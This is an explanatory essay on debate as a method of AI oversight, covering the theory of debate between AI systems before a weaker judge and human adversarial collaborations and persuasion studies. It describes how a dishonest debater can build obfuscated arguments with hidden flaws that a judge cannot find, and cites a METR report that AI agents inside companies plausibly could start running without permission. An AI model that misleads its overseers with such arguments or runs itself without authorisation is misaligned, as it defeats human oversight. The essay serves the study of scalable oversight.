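Carole asks Ann for separate figures for the first and second halves of the records. Ann says 210,000 and 190,000. At least one of these must be false, since they add up to a false total, and Bob names one that is. Ann then splits that half in two, and they continue in the same way. After ten rounds, 1,024 sales remain in dispute, and after 20 rounds only one does. Carole looks it up and finds that Ann was wrong. Carole has checked 20 additions and a single record.

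If Ann had told the truth throughout, any record Bob led Carole to would have confirmed what Ann said. Ann therefore does best to give the right total at the start. The same method works for a long chain of steps. If Ann says what a program will produce after a million steps, Bob can ask for its state after half a million and say which half of the run contains the mistake.

Carole has to accept that a debater who gives one false figure loses. Irving and colleagues contrast this rule with competitive debating, where speakers lose points for leaving any argument unanswered. They worry that a judge who hears one moving argument and sees a weaker one refuted may still believe the moving one.

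### What perfect debaters could prove

A judge works in polynomial time if the time she needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can settle only questions she can work out directly. With one adviser, she can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check, such as whether a workable timetable exists. Irving and colleagues show that with two optimal debaters, she can decide any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

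For example, a computer can work out who would win a board game with a limited number of turns, if both sides played perfectly, by trying every line of play. This may take longer than the age of the universe, but the computer has to remember only the line it is currently trying. A judge with two perfect players can find the winner by watching them play one game and checking that they follow the rules. The proof generalizes this by putting any problem in PSPACE in the form "is there a first statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement, and so on, that ends in the judge saying yes?", which asks whether the first debater can force a win.

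The result assumes optimal play, which means each debater chooses as well as if it had examined every possible continuation. A debate of 100 moves with two options each has about 10³⁰ of them. The result also assumes that the judge applies her final test without error. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how little of a debate the judge needs to read to decide it. In its procedure, Ann writes out every step of a computation, and Bob gives the number of one step he says is wrong. Carole, the judge, reads Bob's number, Ann's result for that step, and the two earlier results it uses. For a computation of a billion steps, Bob's number has 30 binary digits and each result has one, so Carole reads 33 digits in all. For any problem in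 PSPACE, the amount she has to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

Carole can't do much better than this. With 19 yes-or-no readings, she can reach at most 524,287 different places, even if she chooses each one based on what she has already read. So if the answer depends on each of a million facts, she may miss one that changes it. A judge who looks in random places and accepts being wrong a third of the time still needs at least 17 readings.

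These figures count only what the judge reads. Ann may have to write an enormous transcript, and both debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could still read so little if the debaters had limited computing power, and whether this happens in debates between actual language models.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob could always say which half of the sales figures was wrong because he had counted the sales. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which the honest debater can't do this. Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems before judges who knew less physics, and changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to cheat. For example, some debaters used a vague word and decided later what it meant. Barnes and Christiano then let the opponent question one of the speaker's teammates,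 who had seen the debate only up to that word. But they found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which neither debater can find the flaw.

To construct one for a false claim, F, Ann picks another claim, A, that is equally likely to be true or false as far as she and Bob can tell. She then argues that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. Because F is false, exactly one of these steps is false. If A is true, it's the second step, and if A is false, it's the first. Bob knows that one step is false but can't tell which. Ann then supports each step with two more of the same kind, using a new claim each time.

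| Levels | Steps at the lowest level | False steps | Chance that a given step is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 75% |
| 5 | 32 | 1 | 96.9% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 99.9% |

After ten levels, each step is 99.9% likely to be true and so looks sound, but the conclusion is certainly false. If Carole checks one step at random, she has less than a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw. She would have to check 512 steps to have an even chance. Bob can't help her, because he can only guess where the flaw is.

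A long, correct argument can look the same to Carole as a flawed one. In both cases, every step she checks is true, while the other side insists that there must be a mistake somewhere. Ann might offer a flawed argument honestly, since mathematicians have sometimes believed flawed proofs for years.

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a very large number set as a challenge in cryptography, to illustrate the problem. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X either. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater might convince her that factoring is much harder than checking the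 test, so failing to find a mistake is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. In honest arguments that had about 30 steps before they were half complete, the two sides' largest disagreement over a single step was between about 100% and 96% confidence. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. An expert may sense that an opponent has set up a problem in a needlessly messy way, but someone who hasn't solved many such problems can't check this.

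Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would expose a flaw. The argument must be either short compared with the computation available or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it. If the honest debater is limited to polynomial time, they think debate can verify only claims whose complete proof could be written out and checked in polynomial time, a much smaller class than PSPACE. Brown-Cohen, Irving and their co-authors have since designed one procedure for arguments that a debater can write out in full and another for robust arguments.

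### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a procedure in which Ann writes out her entire argument in steps that Carole can check one at a time. Bob names a step that he says is wrong, and Carole checks only that one. Ann can no longer support a claim with another that she hasn't spelled out. To deny that RSA-2048 has factors, she would have to write out a check of every candidate factor, which is far too much work. If her complete argument contains a mistake, Bob can find it by going through the steps.

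For an argument of T steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. The procedure is called doubly efficient because it limits the honest debater's work as well as the judge's.

People may answer the same question differently, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for judgements that vary. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and the plan says to leave out studies with clear flaws. Ann leaves one out and estimates that 75% of people would say it has a clear flaw. If Bob disputes her estimate, human raters look at that one study, and Ann wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

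When a step has a 75% chance of going one way, somebody has to make the random draw. If Ann made every draw, she could choose outcomes that were plausible at each step but absurd overall. Irving and colleagues noticed this problem in 2018 and left it open. In the 2023 procedure, Ann and Bob each pick a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, then add the two and keep only the part after the decimal point. The result is random as long as at least one of them picks at random.

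Small errors in Ann's estimates can still add up over a long argument, so the guarantee requires a limit, K, on how sensitive the conclusion is to them. If no estimate is off by more than 0.001, the probability of the final answer can be off by at most K × 0.001. The number of ratings needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it does grow with the square of K. With the constants in the published procedure, it is about 20 million even when K is 1. The honest side is then guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning, though repeating the debate raises that chance. A practical version could presumably use far fewer ratings.

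The more basic limitation is that Ann has to write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of a computation a person can check may be too long to produce, even when an AI system can check a short version. If the system needs 10,000 steps and a person needs the cube of that number, the written version has a trillion steps.

### Giving probabilities to the steps

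*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that explore only part of an argument, but changes each side's task. Ann, the prover, breaks the claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Ann says whether the claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. Ann earns a small reward, which is higher on average the more Bob's probability agrees with her answer.
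2. Ann may bet that Bob's probability for the claim is too high or too low. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims whose answers would settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. Bob's new probabilities imply a figure for the claim, which settles Ann's bet. She wins if it differs from his earlier figure in the direction she chose, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
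5. Ann chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. When they reach a subclaim simple enough for Carole, Ann may bet on Bob's probability for it in the same way, and Carole's ruling settles the bet.

Whatever Ann earns, Bob loses. If the procedure is set up for less stable arguments, the stakes rise faster from round to round.

When this is applied to the obfuscated argument with 1,024 steps, Bob starts by saying that F is certainly false. Ann offers her two supporting steps, and Bob says that exactly one is true, with a 50% chance for each. This agrees with what he said about F, so Ann can't win a bet on the difference. She picks one, and Bob gives each of the two steps beneath it a 75% chance of being true. His figure rises at each level until it reaches 1,023/1,024 for the step that Carole checks.

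Ann doesn't know where the flaw is, so she doesn't know which way Bob is wrong. If she bets that his last figure is too low, she wins 1/1,024 of a point in 1,023 of every 1,024 debates and loses 1,023/1,024 of a point in the other one, so her average gain is zero. She also misses the reward in step 1, because she gave the wrong answer about F.

Ann could do better if she knew where the flaw was. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Ann uses, Bob has one that keeps her average winnings from these bets close to zero. Bob's strategy needs more computation than Ann's, but not vastly more, because it can use hers. So apart from a small margin, Ann's earnings depend on how often her opening answers are right. The researchers also prove that an honest Ann who can answer all her own subclaims, and whose breakdown is stable, earns at least a fixed amount whatever Bob does. Therefore,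 if Bob responds well to her strategy, Ann does best by answering almost all questions correctly. This guarantee holds on average over many questions, so Carole cannot use it to tell who is right in a particular debate.

### The price of stability

A breakdown is stable if small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the claim. More exactly, it is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. This bound must hold however the errors are correlated.

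Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and Ann claims that most of the studies support it. About 50 of the 200 would have to be wrong to change the conclusion. If errors always came in groups of 50, a 25% chance of error in each supporting study would be enough to make the conclusion fail every time, so ρ is 4. In a proof of 1,024 steps that are all necessary, ρ is 1,024. If each step has a 1/1,024 chance of being wrong and no two steps are ever wrong together, the proof always fails, as Ann's obfuscated argument does.

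This means an honest debater with a correct but delicate proof can lose. Bob can defeat it by slightly doubting every step, and the procedure can't distinguish it from an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the errors are on the safe side. When stability fails, Bob can still counter false arguments, but some true ones are rejected. They suggest that debaters could submit mathematical subclaims as computer-checked proofs and use this kind of debate for evidence that doesn't depend on any single item.

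Even stable arguments can require many debates and a lot of computation. The difference in reward between honesty and dishonesty shrinks with each level, so the number of debates needed to learn from it grows as ρᵈ for a breakdown with d levels. With ρ of 4 and five levels, this is about a thousand. In the proof, Bob's computation also grows about eightfold with each subclaim Ann adds to a breakdown, because he has to consider every combination of answers. So Ann couldn't present 300 studies at once, and would have to arrange them in small groups.

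The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and co-authored the July 2026 revision. The corrected definition limits only the overall probability that each subclaim is wrong.

The construction in the proof is also impossible to carry out. It builds Bob's strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, and finding those answers would take an impossible amount of computation. The proof therefore shows that a strategy of moderate size exists, but not that training would find it.

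### A first test with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models for both roles. The questions were multiple-choice and concerned passages often several thousand words long. Both debaters started from the same language model, first one with a billion parameters and then ones with three and eight billion. Stronger commercial models replaced the human judge at the end of each debate.

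Guan and Hou's rewards followed the theory fairly closely. They trained the estimator to improve its Brier score, and rewarded the prover for leading the debate to subclaims where the estimator was wrong and for breaking claims down in ways that led to correct answers. They updated the estimator five times as often as the prover, in line with Brown-Cohen and colleagues' advice that Bob should have time to adapt to Ann.

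Neither the estimator nor the prover learned its role. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with the smallest model, and its Brier score fluctuated without steady improvement at all three sizes. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, it gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though it was given the passage. The smallest prover earned mostly negative rewards and its behaviour hardly changed from that of the original model, while the larger provers earned about zero. In the sample debate, the first subclaim did not properly represent the claim it was supposed to settle, and the next had no direct connection to the first.

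Guan and Hou argue that the failure comes from a mismatch between the incentives and the way models learn, not just from a lack of scale. Their evidence can't distinguish between these explanations. The models were very small by current standards, and even the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. If the prover's behaviour barely changed, it had not learned to respond to the incentives. Its incoherent subclaims also violated the theory's assumptions from the start, since the guarantee for an honest prover requires subclaims whose answers settle the claim. The debates were too shallow for the kind of obfuscation that the procedure is meant to prevent, and Guan and Hou did not measure it.

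The paper says that its results don't refute the theory. It recommends first making sure that the judge's rulings are consistent, then training the estimator alone on coherent subclaims until its probabilities are reliable. Giving the prover deep arguments with hidden flaws would make sense only after the two models can learn together.

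## Adversarial collaboration and arbiters in disputes between human experts

Scientists who disagree usually publish critiques and replies in which each side cites experiments from its own laboratory. Each side therefore has the advantage of choosing its own tests. In an adversarial collaboration, the two sides design a test together and publish the result jointly, usually with the help of a neutral colleague called the arbiter.

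*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) sets out a procedure that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman first drafted. In outline, it has six steps.

1. The disputants choose an arbiter whom both trust.
2. They agree on a first experiment. Each says which results would change their mind, at least to some extent, and how they would interpret results they don't expect. The arbiter records this so that nobody can misremember it later.
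3. The arbiter coordinates the work, collects the data and settles disagreements about procedure.
4. Both sides accept in advance that the first experiment will be inconclusive, and each may propose one more.
5. They publish a single article. The arbiter reports the results and the conclusions they share, and each side can add a discussion of limited length.
6. The arbiter controls the data, and may publish with only one side if the other refuses to cooperate.

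Without the last step, whichever side disliked the results could suppress them. They presented the method as new, but acknowledged in an erratum that Edwin Locke had earlier worked in a similar way with two antagonists, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

The second step requires less than agreement about the answer. Two people can agree on how strong a result is as evidence and still disagree about the claim, as Ann and Bob did after the news about the novelist's cottage.

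### Kahneman, Hertwig and the bank teller

Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people about a fictional woman named Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who worried about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. They found that most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky called the mistake a conjunction effect and argued that people were judging by how closely Linda resembled each description.

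Other psychologists argued that such mistakes shrink or disappear if people estimate how many women like Linda fit a description instead of estimating a probability. When Kahneman and Tversky tried this, they still found the effect when each person judged only one of the two descriptions. Ralph Hertwig blamed the word "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites people who are either, so some participants might have taken "bank tellers and active feminists" to include every active feminist. Hertwig asked students in Munich about 1,000 women like Linda. On average they estimated that 132 were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 were "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

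Kahneman accepted that "and" can be ambiguous but doubted that participants had misread it. He also thought "who are" was too strong a hint at the right answer. Hertwig then proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which he predicted would remove the effect. Kahneman predicted that it would not. Barbara Mellers served as arbiter and collected the data. The table gives each group's average estimate of how many out of 100 women like Linda fit the one description it judged.

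| | Bank tellers | Version with "and" | Version with "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: one unrelated item to judge as well** | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| **Experiment 2: no other items** | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| **Experiment 3: five other items, ranked first** | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first experiment favoured Kahneman. But a second story, about a man called James, produced no conjunction effect with any wording, and the three suspected that the unrelated items had interfered. Hertwig removed these items in his additional experiment. The effect then disappeared with "and are" but not with "and", as he had predicted. Kahneman called this a complete surprise. In his own experiment, Kahneman added more items, and the effect returned with both wordings and in both stories.

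Hertwig and Kahneman agreed that unrelated items lead people to make comparisons, and that comparisons make the effect more likely, but they disagreed about why. Kahneman thought comparison encourages quick judgement by resemblance, while a single item makes people think about the wording. He considered Hertwig's explanation conclusively rejected by the first and third experiments. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity mattered less in those experiments, but thought it too early to rule it out. He objected that an experimenter could make the effect come and go by choosing the other items, since those in the third experiment had lowered the estimate for bank tellers and barely changed the estimate for "and are". His objection fits the change from the second experiment to the third, but not the results of the first, where the estimate for bank tellers was slightly higher than in the second and the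 estimate for "and are" was almost twice as high.

Later evidence supports Kahneman on the original question. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study in 2021 (*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*). They found the effect for Linda and no support for the idea that ambiguity causes it. But they found no effect for James, so judgement by resemblance doesn't produce the mistake in every story.

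### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate consortium, a group of neuroscientists, used the same approach on a much larger scale to test two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front, playing a central role. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters think the relevant network is mainly at the back of the brain.

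Supporters of two theories of consciousness, global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory, worked with neutral researchers to choose the predictions, the criteria for passing or failing, and how to interpret each possible outcome. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan. Neutral teams then collected and analysed all the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 256 people, who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional magnetic resonance imaging, measured the magnetic fields from the brains of 102, and recorded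 from electrodes inside the skulls of 34 epilepsy patients.

| | Workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where brain activity reveals what a person sees** | At the front too | Best at the back, with nothing gained by adding the front | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back reliably showed which way a face was turned. Adding the front didn't help. |
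| **Activity while an image is in view** | Bursts at the front when it appears and when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as it lasts | The front responded when the image appeared but not when it disappeared. Activity at 25 of 657 electrodes at the back lasted as long as the image. |
| **Synchronized activity** | Brief, between the front and areas specialized for faces or objects | Sustained, among areas at the back | The agreed measure supported neither. An exploratory one found brief links of both kinds. |

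The missing response at the front of the brain is the more serious failure. None of the 655 electrodes there showed the predicted pair of bursts. Weak instruments are an unlikely explanation, because many of those electrodes responded strongly when the image appeared, and electrodes elsewhere responded when it disappeared. Supporters of integrated information theory have a better explanation for the missing synchronization, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where they expected it, compared with 472 at the front.

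Ferrante and colleagues gave no verdict, but invited readers to weigh the evidence and let the supporters of each theory add their own interpretation. As they had acknowledged, the study could test only where in the brain each theory locates consciousness, not the theory's mathematical or computational core. Supporters can therefore change the location their theory predicts and keep its core. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, workspace supporters have since published their own interpretation of the data.

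The dispute was already bitter before the full results came out. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes the debate between theorists as "at times, acrimonious" and says it reached a low point in 2023. That year, after the consortium announced its first findings, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. The joint test and its published criteria did not prevent a dispute over whether the theory was worth testing.

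The findings did help settle a narrower dispute. The neuroscientist Christof Koch had bet the philosopher David Chalmers that science would by then have found how the brain produces consciousness. Koch conceded, and Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness* cites the consortium's results as support for his concession. He could concede that the question was still open without giving up integrated information theory.

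The consortium had ranked its predictions by importance, but the two sides had not agreed how much each result should change anyone's confidence in the theories. Ferrante and colleagues say that researchers urgently need a quantitative method for combining such results. Without one, supporters and critics can disagree about whether a theory that passes one test and fails another has been refuted. Meanwhile, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice, and *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* makes part of the human data available for reanalysis.

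### Looking for the crux

Before two people can design a test, they have to know which sub-question matters. Double crux is a conversational method for finding it. Each person looks for cruxes, which are factual questions where changing their mind would also change their conclusion. If they share a crux, they investigate it instead of arguing about the main question.

Goldhaber, in *Epistemics at Scale*, gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in because they disagree about whether it has crocodiles. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of crocodiles is 10% and Bob thinks it is 90%. Both think swimming has a 95% chance of being safe if there are no crocodiles and a 5% chance if there are. Ann therefore puts the overall chance that swimming is safe at 86%, and Bob puts it at 14%. If they find out whether there are crocodiles, this 72-point gap disappears,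 whatever the answer.

This works because Ann and Bob disagree about the crocodiles. If they gave crocodiles the same probability and still disagreed about swimming, neither could expect the answer to bring them closer. Each person's expected credence after learning the answer equals their current credence, so any answer that narrowed the gap would be offset by another that widened it. A useful double crux therefore has to matter to both people and be something they currently disagree about.

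The evidence for the method is thin. Goldhaber, who has often tried it, reports that it "rarely works", even between well-meaning people who want the truth. After an hour, participants tend to say only that they understand each other better. Some views also have no crux. Goldhaber supports free markets because of a thousand examples of their working well, and giving up any one of them would change little. An argument that doesn't depend on any single fact is suitable for debate between a prover and an estimator, since a claim resting on 200 studies could survive a few mistakes. But it also leaves people who disagree without a specific point to focus on.

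### Forecasters who disagreed about AI risk

The most careful measurement of cruxes comes from a dispute about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) defines as human extinction or a collapse in population or economic output lasting at least a million years. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about this risk and 11 sceptics. The worried group were experts in the field. Staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them. The sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events.

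Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls with help from moderators. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The median sceptic's forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's went from 25% to 20%. Little of even this change came from the discussion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

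Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts most. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of participants, one from each group, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

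Even with this figure, the answer could still change some people's forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a comparatively informative question, in which a worried person starts with a forecast of 25% and thinks a reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7%. The answer matters a good deal to this person's forecast, but it need not bring them closer to a sceptic.

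The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that people who disagree strongly probably have no single question that would bring them much closer, because if they had one they would already disagree less. This isn't always so, since Ann and Bob could disagree strongly about the lake until somebody looks for crocodiles. A better explanation for the lack of such a question is that experts and superforecasters in an earlier tournament had often agreed about the near future while disagreeing about extinction. The two groups in the 2023 collaboration also had different cruxes. Worried participants would learn most from progress in making AI systems safe, and sceptics from new lethal technologies or demonstrations of AI seeking power.

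Both groups expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. Their probabilities for a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were also similar, at 30% and 40%. They differed mainly over timing. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant extinction for others. A forecasting question that resolves by 2030 can do little to test either starting point. *Why They Disagree*, a later analysis of podcast discussions of AI risk, sorts such differences into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises,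 and no forecast can settle the definitional or moral ones.

These forecasts show what 22 people thought in 2023, and events since then have not clearly vindicated either group's methods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk persuasion tournament* examined 38 questions from the earlier tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were equally accurate overall, and both underestimated progress in AI.

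METR has since reported evidence on the crux about its findings. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without permission on a small scale, but could not have hidden a large operation from an active investigation or survived a determined effort to shut them down. This meets part of the forecasters' condition, but not the part about avoiding shutdown. METR expects more robust operations of this kind to become much more plausible within months, so the question may have a clear answer well before 2030.

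### When arguments change minds online

The participants in these projects were experts who had agreed to a procedure. Change My View, a Reddit forum, provides evidence about ordinary arguments. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a badge called a delta to a reply that changes their mind. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) used language models to label the tactics in replies to about 3,000 posts and estimated how well each tactic predicted a delta.

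Conceding a point or offering a compromise was the best predictor of success (coefficient +0.86), followed by building empathy and rapport (+0.39). Changing the subject (−0.48) and challenging the other person's assumptions and arguments (−0.37) predicted failure. Logical reasoning and evidence, the most common tactic, had a small negative coefficient (−0.16), and citing authorities made no clear difference.

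These figures don't show that conceding more would persuade more people. Someone who concedes a point may already agree with the poster about most things, and so be asking for a smaller change of mind. The discussions come from a collection released in 2016, the users had volunteered to have their minds changed, and the language models may have mislabelled some tactics. A delta also shows only that a user's opinion changed, not that it became more accurate.

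Freeborn and colleagues suggest that a direct challenge draws attention to background beliefs that the two people don't share, so the same evidence moves their opinions further apart. They cite polls from 2018, when Christine Blasey Ford and the judge Brett Kavanaugh both testified to the US Senate about her accusation against him. Before the hearing, 32% of Americans believed Ford, 26% believed Kavanaugh and 42% were unsure. Afterwards, 45% believed Ford, 33% believed Kavanaugh and 22% were unsure. A concession may help because it shows that the speaker shares some of the listener's assumptions, though the study of the forum did not test that explanation.

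People's beliefs about who they are arguing with may also affect how easily they are persuaded. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people debated either a person or an AI system and then guessed which it had been. Those who thought it was an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view. They may have yielded more readily to a machine, or they may have changed their minds first and then preferred to think that a machine had persuaded them. But the effect of good arguments from AI doesn't depend entirely on such beliefs. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations with an AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought it was human.

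### What arbiters achieve

Mellers got Kahneman and Hertwig to agree on tests and their results, and to accept one new fact, that unrelated items change people's answers. The neutral researchers in the consciousness study got the theorists to agree on the tests and the criteria, but the theorists went on disputing what the results meant. In the AI project, the moderators helped the groups understand each other and write precise questions, but the groups never found a test that both expected to matter much. None of these projects produced agreement on the main conclusion.

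This pattern appears to be common. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their views enough. If the participants had judged the results impartially, at least a few should have thought the results favoured their opponents, unless mainly the winners answered the survey.

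Often, though, neither side won outright. An arbiter of several collaborations told Isch and colleagues that both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, rigidity-of-extremes, or symmetry*, Bowes and colleagues (2025) studied 6,181 Americans to test whether conservatives, extremists or neither are especially slow to revise their beliefs. What they found varied with how they posed the question.

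Much of an arbiter's work is keeping the project going. The arbiters in the survey paused heated meetings, negotiated with each side in separate emails and pressed busy people to meet deadlines. One analysed the data without knowing which group of participants was which, so she couldn't favour either side. Most of the scholars said that conflict had been minor or absent and that the work was better than their other research, and 27 of the 29 would consider doing it again. But all their projects had finished or nearly finished, and scholars whose collaborations collapsed might have answered differently. The amount of work arbiters do also limits how many disputes can be handled this way, which is one reason to welcome AI help of the kind Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*.

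An arbiter has less power than the judges in the Rootclaim debate, who could declare a winner, but the judges' ruling didn't change the loser's mind either. Jointly designed tests are more useful to someone like Carole. Even if neither side is persuaded, she can rely on the results because both sides accepted the design, and she can see exactly where their interpretations differ.

Adversarial collaboration requires both sides to take part, and scholars who suspect that their theory is wrong have the most reason to refuse. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting less prominent supporters of a theory when its leading defenders stay away. Mellers and colleagues hoped that scholars would one day feel obliged to accept such offers. A refusal could then suggest that a scholar doubts the theory. As long as offers are rare and the work is hard, though, scholars can decline for many innocent reasons.

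## Experiments with AI debaters and weaker judges

Researchers who study AI debaters can always fill both sides of a dispute and rerun it under different rules, whereas scholars can refuse to join an adversarial collaboration. These experiments usually use questions with known answers and a judge, either a person or a language model, who knows less or reasons less well than the debaters. The judge answers without help, after consultancy, or after a debate, and the researchers compare how often each method leads to the right answer.

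Debate's measured advantage over consultancy depends on the kind of consultancy. In the usual version, the experimenter assigns the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser is right half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. If it chooses correctly 75% of the time, the same judge is right 75% of the time. Debate can therefore show a much larger advantage over the usual version than over open consultancy, even when the judge's accuracy with debate is the same in both comparisons.

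### Stories the judge could not read

Many early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard questions about long texts. In the most common design, two debaters read a story and argue for different answers, while the judge sees only the passages they quote. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that one or two turns of debate didn't help people answer the questions. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate between skilled human debaters worked better than consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in those human consultancies, judges made many of their errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

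Debates between language models produced similar gains. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that selecting more persuasive debaters helped them further. Zachary Kenton and colleagues extended the tests that year to mathematics, coding and logic, where nothing was hidden from the judge. But debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller there, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

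A quotation is verifiable evidence. If one debater leaves out the decisive sentence, the other can quote it, which may settle the question. A judge who can read the story gains little from these quotations, so debate can help that judge only by improving their reasoning.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) hid nothing from the judge. A strong model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a logic puzzle. The same model also plays a critic, which reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model rules on whether the solution is correct. The consultancy is open and has no critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, their online account of the work, adds mathematics.

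The judge's score is macro-F1, the average of its performance at recognizing correct solutions and at recognizing wrong ones. If 60.8% of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves them all is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378. In the table, the stronger model in each pair argues and the weaker one judges.

| Task and pair | Solution only | Solution and defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
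|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logic: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash** | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| **Logic: Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5** | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
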